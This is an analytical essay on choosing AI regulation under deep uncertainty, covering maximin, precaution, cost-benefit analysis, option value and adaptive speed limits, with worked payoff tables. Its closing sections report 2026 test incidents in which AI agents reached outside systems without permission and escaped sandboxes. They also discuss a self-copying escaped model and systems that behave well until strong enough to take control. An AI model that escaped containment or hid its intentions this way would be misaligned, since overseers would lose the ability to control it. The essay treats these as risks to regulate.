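Unlike a single credence, a set of probabilities can explain why people prefer the known urn in Ellsberg's experiment. Someone might think the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls out of 100. A bet that pays $100 on either red or black then has a lowest expected value of $40, while the same bet on the known urn has an expected value of $50. Economists call this preference for known probabilities *ambiguity aversion*.

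In *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, the law professor Farber (2022) concedes that ambiguity aversion may be irrational in a laboratory, where people know exactly what could be in the urn. He thinks it is more reasonable outside the laboratory. When two models of the same thing give completely different answers, we probably don't understand it, and the truth may lie outside both models. Similarly, the urn might contain green balls that no one mentioned, or the promised prize might never arrive.

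Risk avoidance, which means giving worse outcomes extra weight, is another reason to concentrate on bad outcomes. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes it from ambiguity aversion. The difference matters when evidence improves. If research narrowed the probability range from 1–30 percent to exactly 5 percent, a government that was averse only to ambiguity would go at full speed, while one that was also risk-avoiding might continue to pace development.

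Always using the bottom of the range is pessimistic, and there are milder ways to treat ambiguity. Farber describes a model by the economists Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji in which the decision-maker weights each candidate probability and marks down options whose expected value varies a lot across those probabilities. Suppose 1 and 12 percent are equally credible. Full speed has an expected value of 386 at 1 percent and 232 at 12 percent, while pacing has 343.5 and 272. The averages are 309 for full speed and about 308 for pacing, so even a slight dislike of variation would favour pacing. However, people who can't agree on a probability may not agree on the weights either.

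Farber sees more promise in the α-maxmin rule, which takes a weighted average of the worst and best expected values in the range, with a weight of α (alpha) on the worst. For a range of 1 to 30 percent, the average is 386 − 406α for full speed and 343.5 − 188.5α for pacing. Full speed is better if α is below about 20 percent, and pacing is better above that. Halting is never the best option, because even the worst value for pacing is above zero. Farber likes the rule because it takes only simple arithmetic and requires officials to state openly how pessimistic they are, instead of leaving that judgement to the experts who build the models.

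When officials apply α-maxmin directly to the payoffs in the table, full speed is worth 400 − 1,400α and pacing is worth 350 − 650α. These are the expected-value formulas with α in place of p, so a 60 percent weight on the worst case leads to the same decision as a belief that danger is 60 percent likely. The advantage of α-maxmin is honesty, since officials do not have to present their degree of caution as a forecast.

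### When halting could also be disastrous

The example has so far assumed that halting is perfectly safe. But a rival that ignores the halt might build a dangerous system of its own, or an engineered disease might spread that AI could have stopped. Suppose there is a third possibility, in which developing AI would go well and halting leads to disaster:

| | AI is safe | AI is dangerous | Halting is disastrous |
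|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 400 | −1,000 | 400 |
| Paced | 350 | −300 | 200 |
| Halt | 0 | 0 | −1,000 |

The worst outcome of halting is now −1,000, the same as for full speed. For pacing it is still −300, so a government that follows maximin switches from halting to pacing. It switches no matter how unlikely the third possibility is, provided that possibility belongs in the table.

The largest regret is now 1,000 for full speed, 300 for pacing and 1,400 for halting, so minimax regret still leads to pacing. The rule that uses a set of probabilities also leads to pacing. If the chance of danger is between 1 and 30 percent and the chance that halting is disastrous is between 1 and 10 percent, the lowest expected value is −20 for full speed, 140 for pacing and −100 for halting.

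With expected value, the effect of the third possibility depends on its probability. At a 60 percent chance of danger, the government would halt if halting were perfectly safe, but it would pace if the chance that halting is disastrous were above 4.7 percent.

### The precautionary principle

Many governments and treaties express caution about new technologies through the *precautionary principle*, a family of principles that say lack of proof is no reason to delay protection against serious harm. A well-known weak version is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. Under this version, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A government that accepts this can't justify full-speed AI development merely because nobody has proved AI dangerous. But it still has to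 choose between pacing and halting development, and it can't tell which is cost-effective without estimating how much each would help.

Strong versions of the precautionary principle, such as the one in the United Nations' 1982 World Charter for Nature, forbid an activity until people understand its possible harms. A government that follows such a principle halts as long as halting is safe. If halting may also be disastrous, the principle forbids halting too, because nobody fully understands its effects either. The principle also forbids pacing, which could lose 300. Sunstein makes this objection in *The Paralyzing Principle*, where he argues that being cautious about everything forbids "every imaginable step, including no step at all".

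Maximin avoids the paralysis in the example because −300 is better than −1,000. But it gives no reason to prefer any option when all of them have the same worst outcome, which may be the case with AI. The −300 for pacing could be an expected value, representing a 30 percent chance of losing 1,000. If so, applying maximin strictly means replacing it with −1,000, which gives all three options the same worst outcome.

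The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed a more limited principle in 2006, using conditions from John Rawls's theory of justice. As *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (Sunstein, 2024) explains it, a government should take precautions against the worst case if it has no reliable probabilities, cares little for the gains it gives up, and could otherwise face an unacceptable outcome. The threat also has to be realistic. Gardiner asks the reader to choose between two gambles without knowing the odds. In the first you win $100 or get shot, and in the second you win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. The second is the better choice because the extra $50 is not worth the danger of being shot.

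Frontier AI plausibly meets the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes. Whether it meets the condition that people care little for the gains depends on what they expect from AI. In Jones's model with a γ of 2, even infinite wealth adds little to an already comfortable life, so someone who expects AI only to make rich countries richer comes close to meeting this condition, but a patient who expects AI to cure a fatal disease does not. Sunstein argues that the condition rarely holds in real disputes, and that removing the worst cases of AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

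If the condition holds, the principle may be trivial, since people should obviously avoid an uncertain catastrophe when they give up almost nothing by doing so. Sunstein therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much a government loses by avoiding it. Suppose one option has outcomes worth between −5 and 10, and another between −6 and 15. Maximin favours the first. That seems wrong if the difference between −5 and −6 is a minor inconvenience and the extra 5 in the best case is valuable, but much more reasonable if that difference is a matter of life and death. Regulators can often answer such questions without knowing any probabilities.

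Sunstein also worries that maximin could use up a society's budget. If a society faced a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, each expensive to remove, following maximin could leave it with no money for dangers that are less severe but 90 percent likely.

He had earlier proposed a precautionary principle specifically for catastrophic harm, and Farber lists its versions from mildest to strictest. The mildest requires regulators to consider even very unlikely catastrophes, which in the example means keeping the column for dangerous AI in the table. A stricter version adds a margin of safety, whose size depends on its cost. Pacing can be seen as insurance of this kind, since it makes the outcome 50 units worse if AI is safe and 700 units better if AI is dangerous. Under the strictest version, regulators try to eliminate the worst case, which means halting, provided halting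 is safe.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, but finds it attractive under four conditions, for example when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In 2024, he wrote that no simple rule is defensible in the hardest cases. He still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, including for AI, when the probability of a genuine catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent.

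Other philosophers doubt that any precautionary rule will work. The philosopher Martin Peterson offered proofs meant to show that a precautionary principle conflicts with other plausible requirements on rational choice. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends them to deep uncertainty, where the principle's supporters thought it was most useful. *There is no core to precaution* replies to Gardiner that no one formula captures precaution, and that precautionary practices can't be ranked from weak to strong. It gives the example of a sailor, who takes various precautions, and says it would be odd to look for a single rule behind them.

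### Maximin as a reason to regulate AI

Tokson applies maximin to AI and concludes that meaningful regulation is better than leaving the companies alone or waiting for more evidence. His example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. In September 2024 he called it a small step in the right direction, and the governor vetoed it later that month.

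But maximin is a poor argument for basic safety requirements. Suppose they would lower the probability of extinction from 5 percent to 1 percent. That would be an enormous achievement, but extinction would still be the worst outcome, so someone who compares only worst outcomes would see no improvement. Someone who applied maximin and thought halting was safe would demand a halt, which is far more than Tokson asks for.

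His conclusion fits better with the rule that uses a set of probabilities. Suppose safety requirements cost 10 units and narrow the probability of danger from 1–30 percent to 1–20 percent. The lowest expected value of full speed then rises from −20 to 110. This is a good reason to adopt them, although pacing, at 155, is still better. The argument depends on evidence that the requirements would lower the top of the range, not on an exact probability.

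Tokson also allows that regulating AI could be a mistake if policymakers expect it to hold back benefits greater than the harms, even though both are uncertain. This concession is sensible, but it requires weighing benefits against harms, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary.

### The case for cost-benefit analysis

*Catastrophic risk, uncertainty, and agency analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022), an article for the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), defends the opposite approach. It argues that American agencies should estimate probabilities and quantify costs and benefits, even for catastrophic risks. The main argument is that deep uncertainty makes no sense for someone who has to act. A person who refuses to put a number on the risk of a terrorist attack on the subway still decides whether to take the train. A policymaker has to choose too, even if the choice is to do nothing, and every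 choice is an implicit bet on how likely the harm is. Phillips-Robins concludes that it is better to state the probability and try to improve the estimate.

This argument establishes less than it seems to. If a government that cares about expected value chooses pacing in the two-column example, it must put the probability of danger between 6.7 and 54 percent. That range is very wide, and the government can't learn from it which probability it ought to use. Some choices also don't reveal a probability, since no single credence fits the choices of people who prefer Ellsberg's known urn for both colours. Sunstein makes a related reply using his two Labradors. Their behaviour around cars and strangers also implies probabilities, but that doesn't mean the dogs know how dangerous the cars are.

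Still, working out the implied probability is a useful check. A minister who accepts the payoffs in the two-column table and wants to halt AI should be able to explain why the probability of danger might be above 54 percent, or why expected value is the wrong standard. A minister who wants full speed should be able to explain why the probability is below 6.7 percent.

Phillips-Robins also argues that maximin is far too cautious. Suppose a new heart drug would probably save thousands of lives, but there is a 0.001 percent chance that the trials missed a danger that would harm millions. Maximin would require the regulator to reject the drug. This is a good objection to using maximin everywhere, but Gardiner wouldn't use maximin here, because the regulator knows the probability and cares about the lives the drug would save.

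The practical objection is harder to answer. No policy can rule out the worst pandemic, so a regulator can't choose a policy by asking which one prevents the worst outcome. A looser principle, that the regulator should do something about the danger, doesn't help much either, because there are many possible measures and the regulator can't adopt them all when money is limited and some are incompatible. Similarly, to choose between safety tests, limits on computing power and research grants for AI, a government has to form some view of how much each would reduce the danger.

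Phillips-Robins doesn't want agencies to rely on numbers alone, and thinks an agency should also be able to defend a policy in words when a result depends on a tiny probability of an enormous loss. Farber goes further and treats the lack of reliable probabilities as a real problem that calls for other methods. In their LawAI articles, the two disagree about whether deep uncertainty exists but agree that a single expected-value figure is not enough.

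Agencies can sometimes decide by comparing the range of possible costs and benefits, without assigning probabilities. Sunstein gives the example of a regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion. It is worth adopting because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. By the same reasoning, a ban on some use of AI is not worth adopting if it would cost at least as much as it could possibly save. This method doesn't work for frontier AI as a whole, because the plausible net benefits range from very large to catastrophically negative.

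Both articles were meant to influence *Circular A-4*, the White House Office of Management and Budget's instructions to federal agencies for analysing the costs and benefits of new regulations. While the office was revising the circular, LawAI (2023) asked it to make clear that important costs and benefits include potential catastrophic and existential threats, even very unlikely ones. The office issued the new version in November 2023, and it applied to proposed regulations from March 2024.

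The revised Circular A-4 did not last long. E&E News' *Trump’s 10-for-1 regs order jettisons rulemaking revamp* reports that President Trump withdrew it in the same order that told agencies to cut ten rules for every new one. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records that the office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 version. Dudley, who once led the White House office that reviews regulations, told E&E News that revoking the newer version was right.

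The 2003 version covers unknown probabilities only briefly. If agencies can't estimate how likely different outcomes are, they may present several scenarios without probabilities, and they should consider doing more research before regulating. Farber complains that the circular doesn't explain how to construct the scenarios or what to do with them. An agency that used it to assess pacing could therefore describe a safe and a dangerous future and still have no method for choosing between them. The circular also covers only regulations that agencies write, so it does not bind Congress when it votes on a bill like the SAFE AI Act.

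### Robust decision making

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed *robust decision making*, a method for using the scenarios to choose a policy. Analysts look for a policy that does reasonably well in many different futures, rather than the one that is best in the most likely future. As Farber describes it, they build a computer model and run each candidate policy through hundreds or even hundreds of thousands of combinations of assumptions. They use statistics to find the policies that do well in most of them, then look for what the failures have in common. They redesign the policies to deal with those failures and run them again.

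A tiny version with 16 futures shows the idea. Suppose nobody knows whether the probability of danger is 2, 10, 30 or 60 percent, or whether pacing would prevent 10, 40, 70 or 90 percent of the loss from dangerous AI. The other payoffs are the same as before, and halting is safe. The table gives the amount by which the expected value of pacing falls short of the best option in each future:

| Probability of danger | Pacing prevents 10% | 40% | 70% | 90% |
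|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 47 | 41 | 35 | 31 |
| 10% | 35 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 400 | 220 | 40 | 0 |

If a shortfall of up to 50 is acceptable, pacing does well enough in 14 of the 16 futures, full speed in 9 and halting in 4. The two futures in which pacing fails both combine a high probability of danger with ineffective pacing. One repair is to start by pacing and halt if it becomes clear that the danger is high and pacing isn't reducing it. This fixes both failures as long as the evidence arrives before the catastrophe. The analysts would have to test the repaired policy against new futures, including ones in which the evidence comes too late, a false alarm causes a needless halt or a rival carries on during the halt.

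The futures are not equally likely, so succeeding in 14 of the 16 does not give a policy an 88 percent chance of success. Anyone who wants halting to look better can add more futures with a 60 percent probability of danger. The method is more useful for finding out when a policy fails than for counting how often it succeeds.

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) recommends robust decision making as an alternative to relying on contested forecasts. Mengesha argues that laboratories' safety policies set thresholds for their own models but neglect what different organisations should do together when prevention fails. For example, if a model copied itself out of a laboratory but couldn't improve itself, it wouldn't be obvious who should do what. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government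 agencies would state in advance how they would respond to such scenarios, so that a public authority could look for gaps and conflicts.

The proposed institution would supply only part of what analysts need. A full analysis also needs a model of how AI capabilities, safety research, governments and rival laboratories affect one another, and a set of alternative policies to test in it. Parts of this exist. Jones varied his assumptions in 10 million simulations, but he calculated the best level of safety spending separately for each combination. A robust analysis would instead fix a level of spending, find the combinations of assumptions under which it fails badly, and revise the policy to address them. Like the underwriters in the proposal by Carpenter and colleagues, analysts who use models can't account for a kind of disaster that nobody has thought of.

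### Which possibilities to include

The main objection to rules that don't use probabilities is that their results depend on which possibilities someone lists. In the example, adding one column changed the choice under maximin from halting to pacing. A critic of pacing could add another column, in which a slowdown lets a dictatorship dominate the world and both pacing and halting are worth −1,000. All three options would then have the same worst outcome, so maximin could not rank them. Such a column is as easy to invent as the second god in the objection to Pascal's wager.

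Expected value also depends on which possibilities are listed, but adding a far-fetched one usually changes the result only slightly because its probability is low. Giving every possibility the same probability, which philosophers call the principle of insufficient reason, makes the problem worse. With two columns, danger has a probability of 50 percent, and pacing is worth 25 units to the government, slightly more than halting. If someone splits danger into "AI escapes control" and "criminals misuse AI", with the same payoffs, the total probability of danger rises to two thirds. The value of pacing then falls to −83 units, so the government halts even though it has no new evidence about the danger.

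The usual reply is to include only realistic possibilities. Gardiner requires this, and the philosopher Hopster writes that everyone working on the precautionary principle seems to agree that far-fetched fantasies don't justify precaution. Hopster defends a version of the principle for cases in which cost-benefit analysis doesn't give an answer.

Phillips-Robins objects that this brings probabilities back. A regulator who decides that a 0.01 percent risk of one accident is too small to matter, but that a 0.001 percent risk of another is not, has to estimate both risks and could then use the estimates in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Sunstein notices the same puzzle, since calling an outcome unrealistic already means giving it some sort of low probability.

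However, deciding whether a possibility is realistic takes less knowledge than estimating its probability. In the two-column example, a government that uses expected value has to know where the chance of danger falls relative to two thresholds, 6.7 percent and 54 percent. To include danger in the table, it only has to judge that the chance isn't negligible. A group whose estimates run from 1 to 60 percent can agree on that, but not on which side of either threshold the chance falls. The judgement can also rest on evidence about how the possibility would come about, which exists for AI but not for the mugger's magic.

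By this standard, the possibility that halting is disastrous is also hard to dismiss if only one country halts, because rival laboratories exist, even if ChinaTalk is right that an American slowdown would slow the Chinese ones too. A dangerous rival would be much less likely if every country with large data centres joined the halt and could check that the others were complying. A government that follows maximin could then remove that possibility from the table if it seemed unrealistic, but it would still have to decide whether to keep the possibility of an engineered disease.

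## Waiting, learning and irreversible steps

The decision rules described so far assume that a government decides once, on today's evidence. Often it can decide later, when it may know more. *Option value* is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. It matters when one of the options can't be undone, and economists first worked it out for wild land. Farmers who leave a forest standing this year can still clear it later, but clearing it now removes the choice.

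Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, showed that expecting to learn more strengthens the case for delaying an irreversible step. This is true even for someone who doesn't mind risk, because waiting lets them act on what they learn.

### What a period of waiting is worth

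Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous. Going ahead yields 100 if it is safe and −1,000 if it is not. Waiting one period cuts the gain to 95, because the benefits arrive later. Going ahead now is worth

0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45.

If waiting is certain to reveal any danger, the government goes ahead only with a safe system, and waiting is worth 0.95 × 95, or 90.25. If waiting reveals nothing, the government faces the same gamble for a smaller gain. Waiting is then worth 90.25 − 50, or 40.25, so the government should have gone ahead at once.

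Most waiting falls between these cases. If d is the chance that waiting reveals a danger that exists, and there are no false alarms, waiting is worth 40.25 + 50d, which is more than 45 when d exceeds 9.5 percent. A fairly poor test is therefore enough to justify a short delay, but a delay that yields no information is a pure loss. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a textbook chapter titled with the economists' term for this kind of option value, makes the latter point about ignorance that nobody can resolve.

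False alarms make waiting less attractive because they lead the government to abandon some safe systems. If waiting reveals half of all real dangers, it is still better than going ahead now as long as the government abandons fewer than 22 percent of the safe systems.

The government can use the same test to decide when to stop waiting. Each further period of waiting gives up 4.75 in expected gains. If each period reveals half of the remaining danger, the first saves 25, the second 12.5, the third 6.25 and the fourth 3.1. The fourth saves less than it gives up, so the government should wait three periods and then go ahead if it has found no danger.

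The value of waiting also depends on how likely the danger seemed at the start. At 0.38 percent, the median superforecaster's figure for extinction by AI, even a perfect test would save only 3.8 units, less than the roughly 5 units lost to the delay. At 20 percent, going ahead now is worth −120 units, so a government that can't learn anything should never go ahead. A government that can test should wait, then proceed only if the system passes and the test catches more than 62 percent of real dangers, since a system that passed a weaker test would still be too risky. The chance to learn can therefore justify continuing a project that would otherwise be abandoned, as well as delaying one that would otherwise go ahead immediately.

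In *Quasi-Option Value*, Fisher and Hanemann (1985) warn against adding option value as a separate benefit, because a proper calculation already includes it. Someone who values waiting at 90.25 and then adds a bonus for keeping options open has counted the same thing twice. Fisher and Hanemann also point out that it may still be right to take an irreversible step now if the benefits are large enough.

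Waiting can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter gives the example of climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending but allows irreversible warming. With AI, a rival might release a system while the government waits. Suppose the rival's system would have the same 5 percent chance of danger and no benefits for the government's own country. If waiting is certain to reveal a danger, it is still better than going ahead as long as the chance of such a release is below 32 percent. If waiting reveals only half of the dangers, the limit is 18 percent.

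### Learning by waiting

The worked case omits the source of the information. Information may arrive as time passes, whatever anyone does with the technology (*learning by waiting*), or people may have to build or use the technology to get it (*learning by doing*). Economists who model AI regulation disagree about how fast AI should spread largely because they make different assumptions about which kind of learning applies.

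In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) assume that we can learn about a new technology's risk by waiting. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. Nobody knows in advance whether the new technology will cause a disaster, but each year without one makes it less likely that one will ever come. If a disaster does come, it damages the sectors that use the new technology, and some of them can't switch back.

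In the working-paper version, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) start with a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and assume that if it is, it takes 20 years to arrive on average. After t quiet years, the probability that it is still to come is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.2e^(−0.05t) + 0.8),

which is 8.4 percent after 20 years, 3.3 percent after 40 and 1.2 percent after 60. Half of the sectors that have adopted the technology can't switch back after a disaster, and the damage is between one and five times a sector's output. The best policy lets the least harmful sectors adopt first and the most harmful last. Adoption begins slowly, then speeds up once a disaster has become unlikely.

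Surprisingly, faster improvement in a new technology can be a reason to adopt it more slowly. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one by 2.6 percent, full adoption should take about 40 years. If the new one improves by 3.8 percent, it should take almost 60. One reason is that a more capable technology does more damage when things go wrong. The other is that when output grows quickly, most of its value lies far in the future, so a few years of delay gives up only a small share of it.

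With these numbers, their formula implies that society should start adopting the faster-growing technology earlier than the slower one, after about 9 years instead of 18. But after 30 years, the faster one should be in about 14 percent of sectors and the slower one in 29 percent. The result holds only if the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. If safeguards kept the damage constant as the technology improved, this reason for slowing down would disappear.

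Without regulation, companies in this model adopt the new technology too early, because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which could be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. A tax that differs by sector would correct both problems, but it would require detailed knowledge of the harms. A cruder measure would keep the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until a disaster has become less likely.

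The figures of 40 and 60 years are illustrative and depend on a guess about how quickly a disaster would become apparent. The assumption about learning is a bigger problem. In the model, a disaster arrives at the same rate however few sectors use the technology, so society can learn about the technology's risks while hardly using it. Acemoglu and Lensman call this a simplification and defend it on the grounds that people can often recognise possible misuses before a technology is in full use. That seems reasonable for disinformation but much less convincing for AI systems that nobody has trained yet. If every laboratory stopped at today's models, 20 years without a disaster would be little evidence about what a much stronger model would do.

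### Learning by doing

Fisher and Hanemann accept that the argument for waiting changes when development itself produces the information. An oil company can't tell whether there is oil off the coast of California until it drills. But biologists can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without clearing it. Fisher and Hanemann thought cases like the forest were more common in environmental disputes, where people are mostly unsure about the value of what they would lose. They add that even when development is informative, the amount needed matters, because there is no reason to drill fifty exploratory wells if one answers the question.

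Gans (2025), in *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, argues that AI is more like the oil field. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely people use AI in each of two periods. Wider use in the first period makes the regulator more likely to discover any harm before the second. If AI is harmful and people adopt it in 40 percent of its possible uses, the regulator has a 40 percent chance of discovering the harm.

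To see what this implies, suppose that full use of AI brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it also does damage of 10 per period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 90 percent as much as the first. The table shows how much of the possible use the regulator should allow in the first period:

| Chance that AI is harmful | No learning | Learning by doing, reversible use | Learning by doing, irreversible use |
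|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 8% | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| 11% | 0% | 100% | 44% |
| 15% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

If there is a 15 percent chance that AI is harmful, a regulator who couldn't learn would reject it, because full use has an expected loss of 0.5 per period. A regulator who can learn from the first period and then withdraw AI if necessary should accept that loss once. There is an 85 percent chance that AI turns out to be harmless, and using it in the second period then yields a benefit of 0.9. The expected gain in the second period is therefore 0.765, which exceeds the first period's expected loss by 0.265.

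If b is the benefit, d the damage and δ the weight on the second period, full use pays when the chance of harm is below (1 + δ)b/(d + δb), here 17.4 percent. (The manuscript version, Gans (2024), has a minus sign in the denominator, but the derivation above it gives a plus.)

When nobody can withdraw AI, learning makes the optimist at 8 percent more cautious and the pessimist at 11 percent bolder. Both should adopt it partway and see what happens. If researchers can instead discover the harm in a laboratory, without anyone using AI in the real world, learning is never a reason to speed up, and it is a reason for optimists to slow down if adoption is irreversible. Gans doubts that laboratory tests can discover every harm, because some depend on how people respond. A test can show whether a chatbot writes good essays, but not what happens to students' motivation once everyone has one.

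In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, an opinion piece, Gans (2024) recommends small experiments instead of a pause, so that people discover harms while they can still limit them. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) reach a related conclusion in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. Their regulator first decides whether a developer may release an AI system at once or must test it in a sandbox, a controlled setting with limited use. After the test, the regulator either allows a public release or has the system withdrawn.

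All this assumes that people survive the harm they learn from. Gans writes mostly about job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity, and he notes that worries about catastrophe mainly concern more general, future AI. If the harm is extinction, nobody will be left to withdraw the system after discovering the harm. His argument carries over to existential risk only if a dangerous system would give some warning in limited use.

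### Adaptive speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. A firm can raise the level of a technology, by developing it further or using it more widely, but can't lower it again. The firm learns from each increase and from each year that passes. The two can interact, for example when a side effect of this year's use becomes visible only years later. The technology is either good or bad for society, and raising its level increases the gain or loss. The firm is more eager than society to go ahead because it bears only part of the harm or gets an outsized share of the gains. It also knows at least as much as the regulator and may know much more.

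Their solution is an *adaptive speed limit*, a cap on how far the technology may advance in each period, which the regulator adjusts as it learns. To find the cap, the regulator works out what it would do if it ran the firm itself with only the information it has. Suppose it would double the computing power used for training this year, then double it again next year if no trouble appeared. This year's cap is then twice the current amount. Next year's cap is four times the current amount if no trouble appears, and stays at twice that amount if it does. Below the cap, the firm can do as it likes and pays no special tax.

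Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy is *robust*, meaning that no other policy gives society a better guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what it wants. Like maximin, the policy guards against the worst case, but only in what the firm knows and wants. The regulator still judges the technology's danger by expected value.

Part of the proof is simple. The firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't, in which case no policy can do better than the regulator running the firm itself. So no policy can guarantee a better result.

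It is harder to show that the speed limit always does at least as well when the firm knows more. Suppose society gains 100 from going ahead if the technology is good and loses 1,000 if it is bad. Society then wants to stop if the chance that the technology is bad is above 1 in 11, or 9.1 percent. A firm that gains the same 100 but bears only 200 of the loss wants to stop only if the chance is above 1 in 3. So whenever the firm chooses to slow down, it has learned something that would make society want to slow down too. The regulator should let it, which is why there is no subsidy for going faster.

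The policy doesn't make the firm reveal what it knows. If the firm privately thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the technology is bad, it will continue up to the cap, although society would want it to stop. The regulator can't prevent this without knowing what the firm knows, so it can only account for the possibility when it sets the cap.

An earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024), explains why a tax alone isn't enough. Its concern is what it calls weak optimism. Suppose several years without an accident lower a firm's estimate of the danger from 35 to 30 percent. The firm goes ahead, but society, with the same evidence, would still want to stop. This pattern is natural for technologies with rare, extreme harms, such as an engineered pandemic, because every year without a disaster makes them look a little safer. Under a simple tax on research, a firm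 could continue like this indefinitely, with no limit on the harm to society, whereas a hard cap would stop it.

### Why the limit needs no commitment

Many policies depend on a threat or promise that the government will later want to abandon. Suppose a regulator threatens to ban a technology permanently if a company develops it too fast. Once the company has done so, a permanent ban would also deprive society of the technology's benefits, so the regulator may back down. A company that expects this will ignore the threat.

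The adaptive speed limit avoids the problem because the cap always follows the path that the regulator thinks best from then on, given what it knows, so the regulator never wants to depart from the policy. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, this is the only robust policy with that property. A pause with a fixed end date lacks it because a regulator that learns something alarming in the last month will want to extend the pause.

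However, the proof assumes that the regulator's goals stay the same. A newly elected government may care more about growth, or less about risk, and nothing in the policy stops it from raising the cap.

Other assumptions matter as much. The firm must be at least as eager as society to go ahead. A more cautious firm, perhaps one that feared lawsuits, might go too slowly even when the technology was good, and a cap wouldn't help. The model also has only one firm. A firm with rivals might carry on after bad news because it expects them to continue anyway, so the regulator couldn't count on it to slow down voluntarily. The regulator must also be able to measure the level of the technology and enforce the cap, which a national regulator can't do with a foreign laboratory.

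The theorem's main limitation is that its regulator starts with a single probability that the technology is bad, so it doesn't help a government that doesn't know whether to believe 0.38 percent or 16 percent. Two regulators with those estimates would set very different speed limits, and both limits would be robust in the theorem's sense. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that where to put the limits, who should decide and how to enforce them are still open questions.

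### What people have learned so far

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was an early test of these ideas. It called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, and had more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories thought developers should first be confident that such systems would have positive effects and manageable risks. The laboratories continued to train stronger systems.

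In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo judged that the letter "seems premature" in hindsight, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and building them had taught people a great deal.

The lack of harm is weak evidence of safety, because even a dangerous gamble usually turns out well. Suppose you think two estimates of the chance that the next generation of models will cause a catastrophe, 5 percent and 0.1 percent, are equally likely to be right. If the models turn out to be harmless, your credence in the higher estimate should fall only from 50 percent to 48.7 percent.

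Their point about learning is stronger. Nobody could have studied the behaviour of GPT-4's successors in 2023 without building them. But in the passage that Gans quotes, the signatories wanted laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would audit. They also didn't ask anyone to stop using GPT-4, so people would have continued to learn from it. A pause would have given people six more months with GPT-4 and perhaps better protocols, but they would have learned about its successors six months later. It is hard to say which would have been worth more.

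Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote this before several incidents of 2026 became public. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, had reached outside systems without permission while developers were testing them. These incidents make it harder to say that stronger systems have been harmless, but they don't refute the judgement about 2023, because the harm was far short of a catastrophe.

Developers also learned things from them that they would not have learned by waiting. Researchers had long predicted that a capable system might pursue its task in ways its developers hadn't authorised. But they couldn't tell from the theory which systems would do it, in what circumstances, or whether the barriers around a test would hold. Developers might have found some of the gaps in those barriers by careful inspection, but they had to run the agents to learn whether the agents would find and use them.

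The tests were meant to provide laboratory learning, in which people study a danger without exposing the outside world to it. When the agents got out, the tests became learning by doing, and outsiders who had not agreed to take part bore some of the harm. This is a problem for anyone who recommends sandboxes, because a trial is a low-risk way to learn only if the sandbox contains the system. With a more capable system, running the test could itself be the dangerous step.

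Some of the incidents became public only months after they happened, so regulators relying on public information learned about them later than they could have. An adaptive speed limit depends on what the regulator knows. If companies report problems late, the cap stays too high in the meantime, even if the companies choose to pause some of their own work. Such a limit therefore needs rules on reporting incidents.

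### The last step

Learning by doing works as long as people can still use what they learn. It fails at a step that could let a dangerous system take control or kill everyone, and lessons from earlier steps may not be enough to prevent this.

Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a line of AI systems is dangerous. If it is, there is one chance in four that the systems misbehave while they are still weak enough for people to stop them, and otherwise they behave well until they are strong enough to win. Even after years of use without trouble, the chance that the systems are dangerous is still

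0.15 / (0.15 + 0.80) = 15.8 percent.

That is above the 9.1 percent at which society should stop in the earlier example, and further use at the same scale won't lower it. Evidence that distinguishes a safe system from one that is biding its time might lower it, and could come from research on how models work internally. If the initial chance of danger were 5 percent instead of 20, it would fall to 3.8 percent, and society should take the last step.

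The incidents of 2026 are slightly encouraging here because they show that at least some systems misbehave early enough for people to notice. They can't show how many dangerous systems would do the same, because a system that behaved well until it was strong enough to win would not have caused an incident.

### Adoption that is hard to reverse

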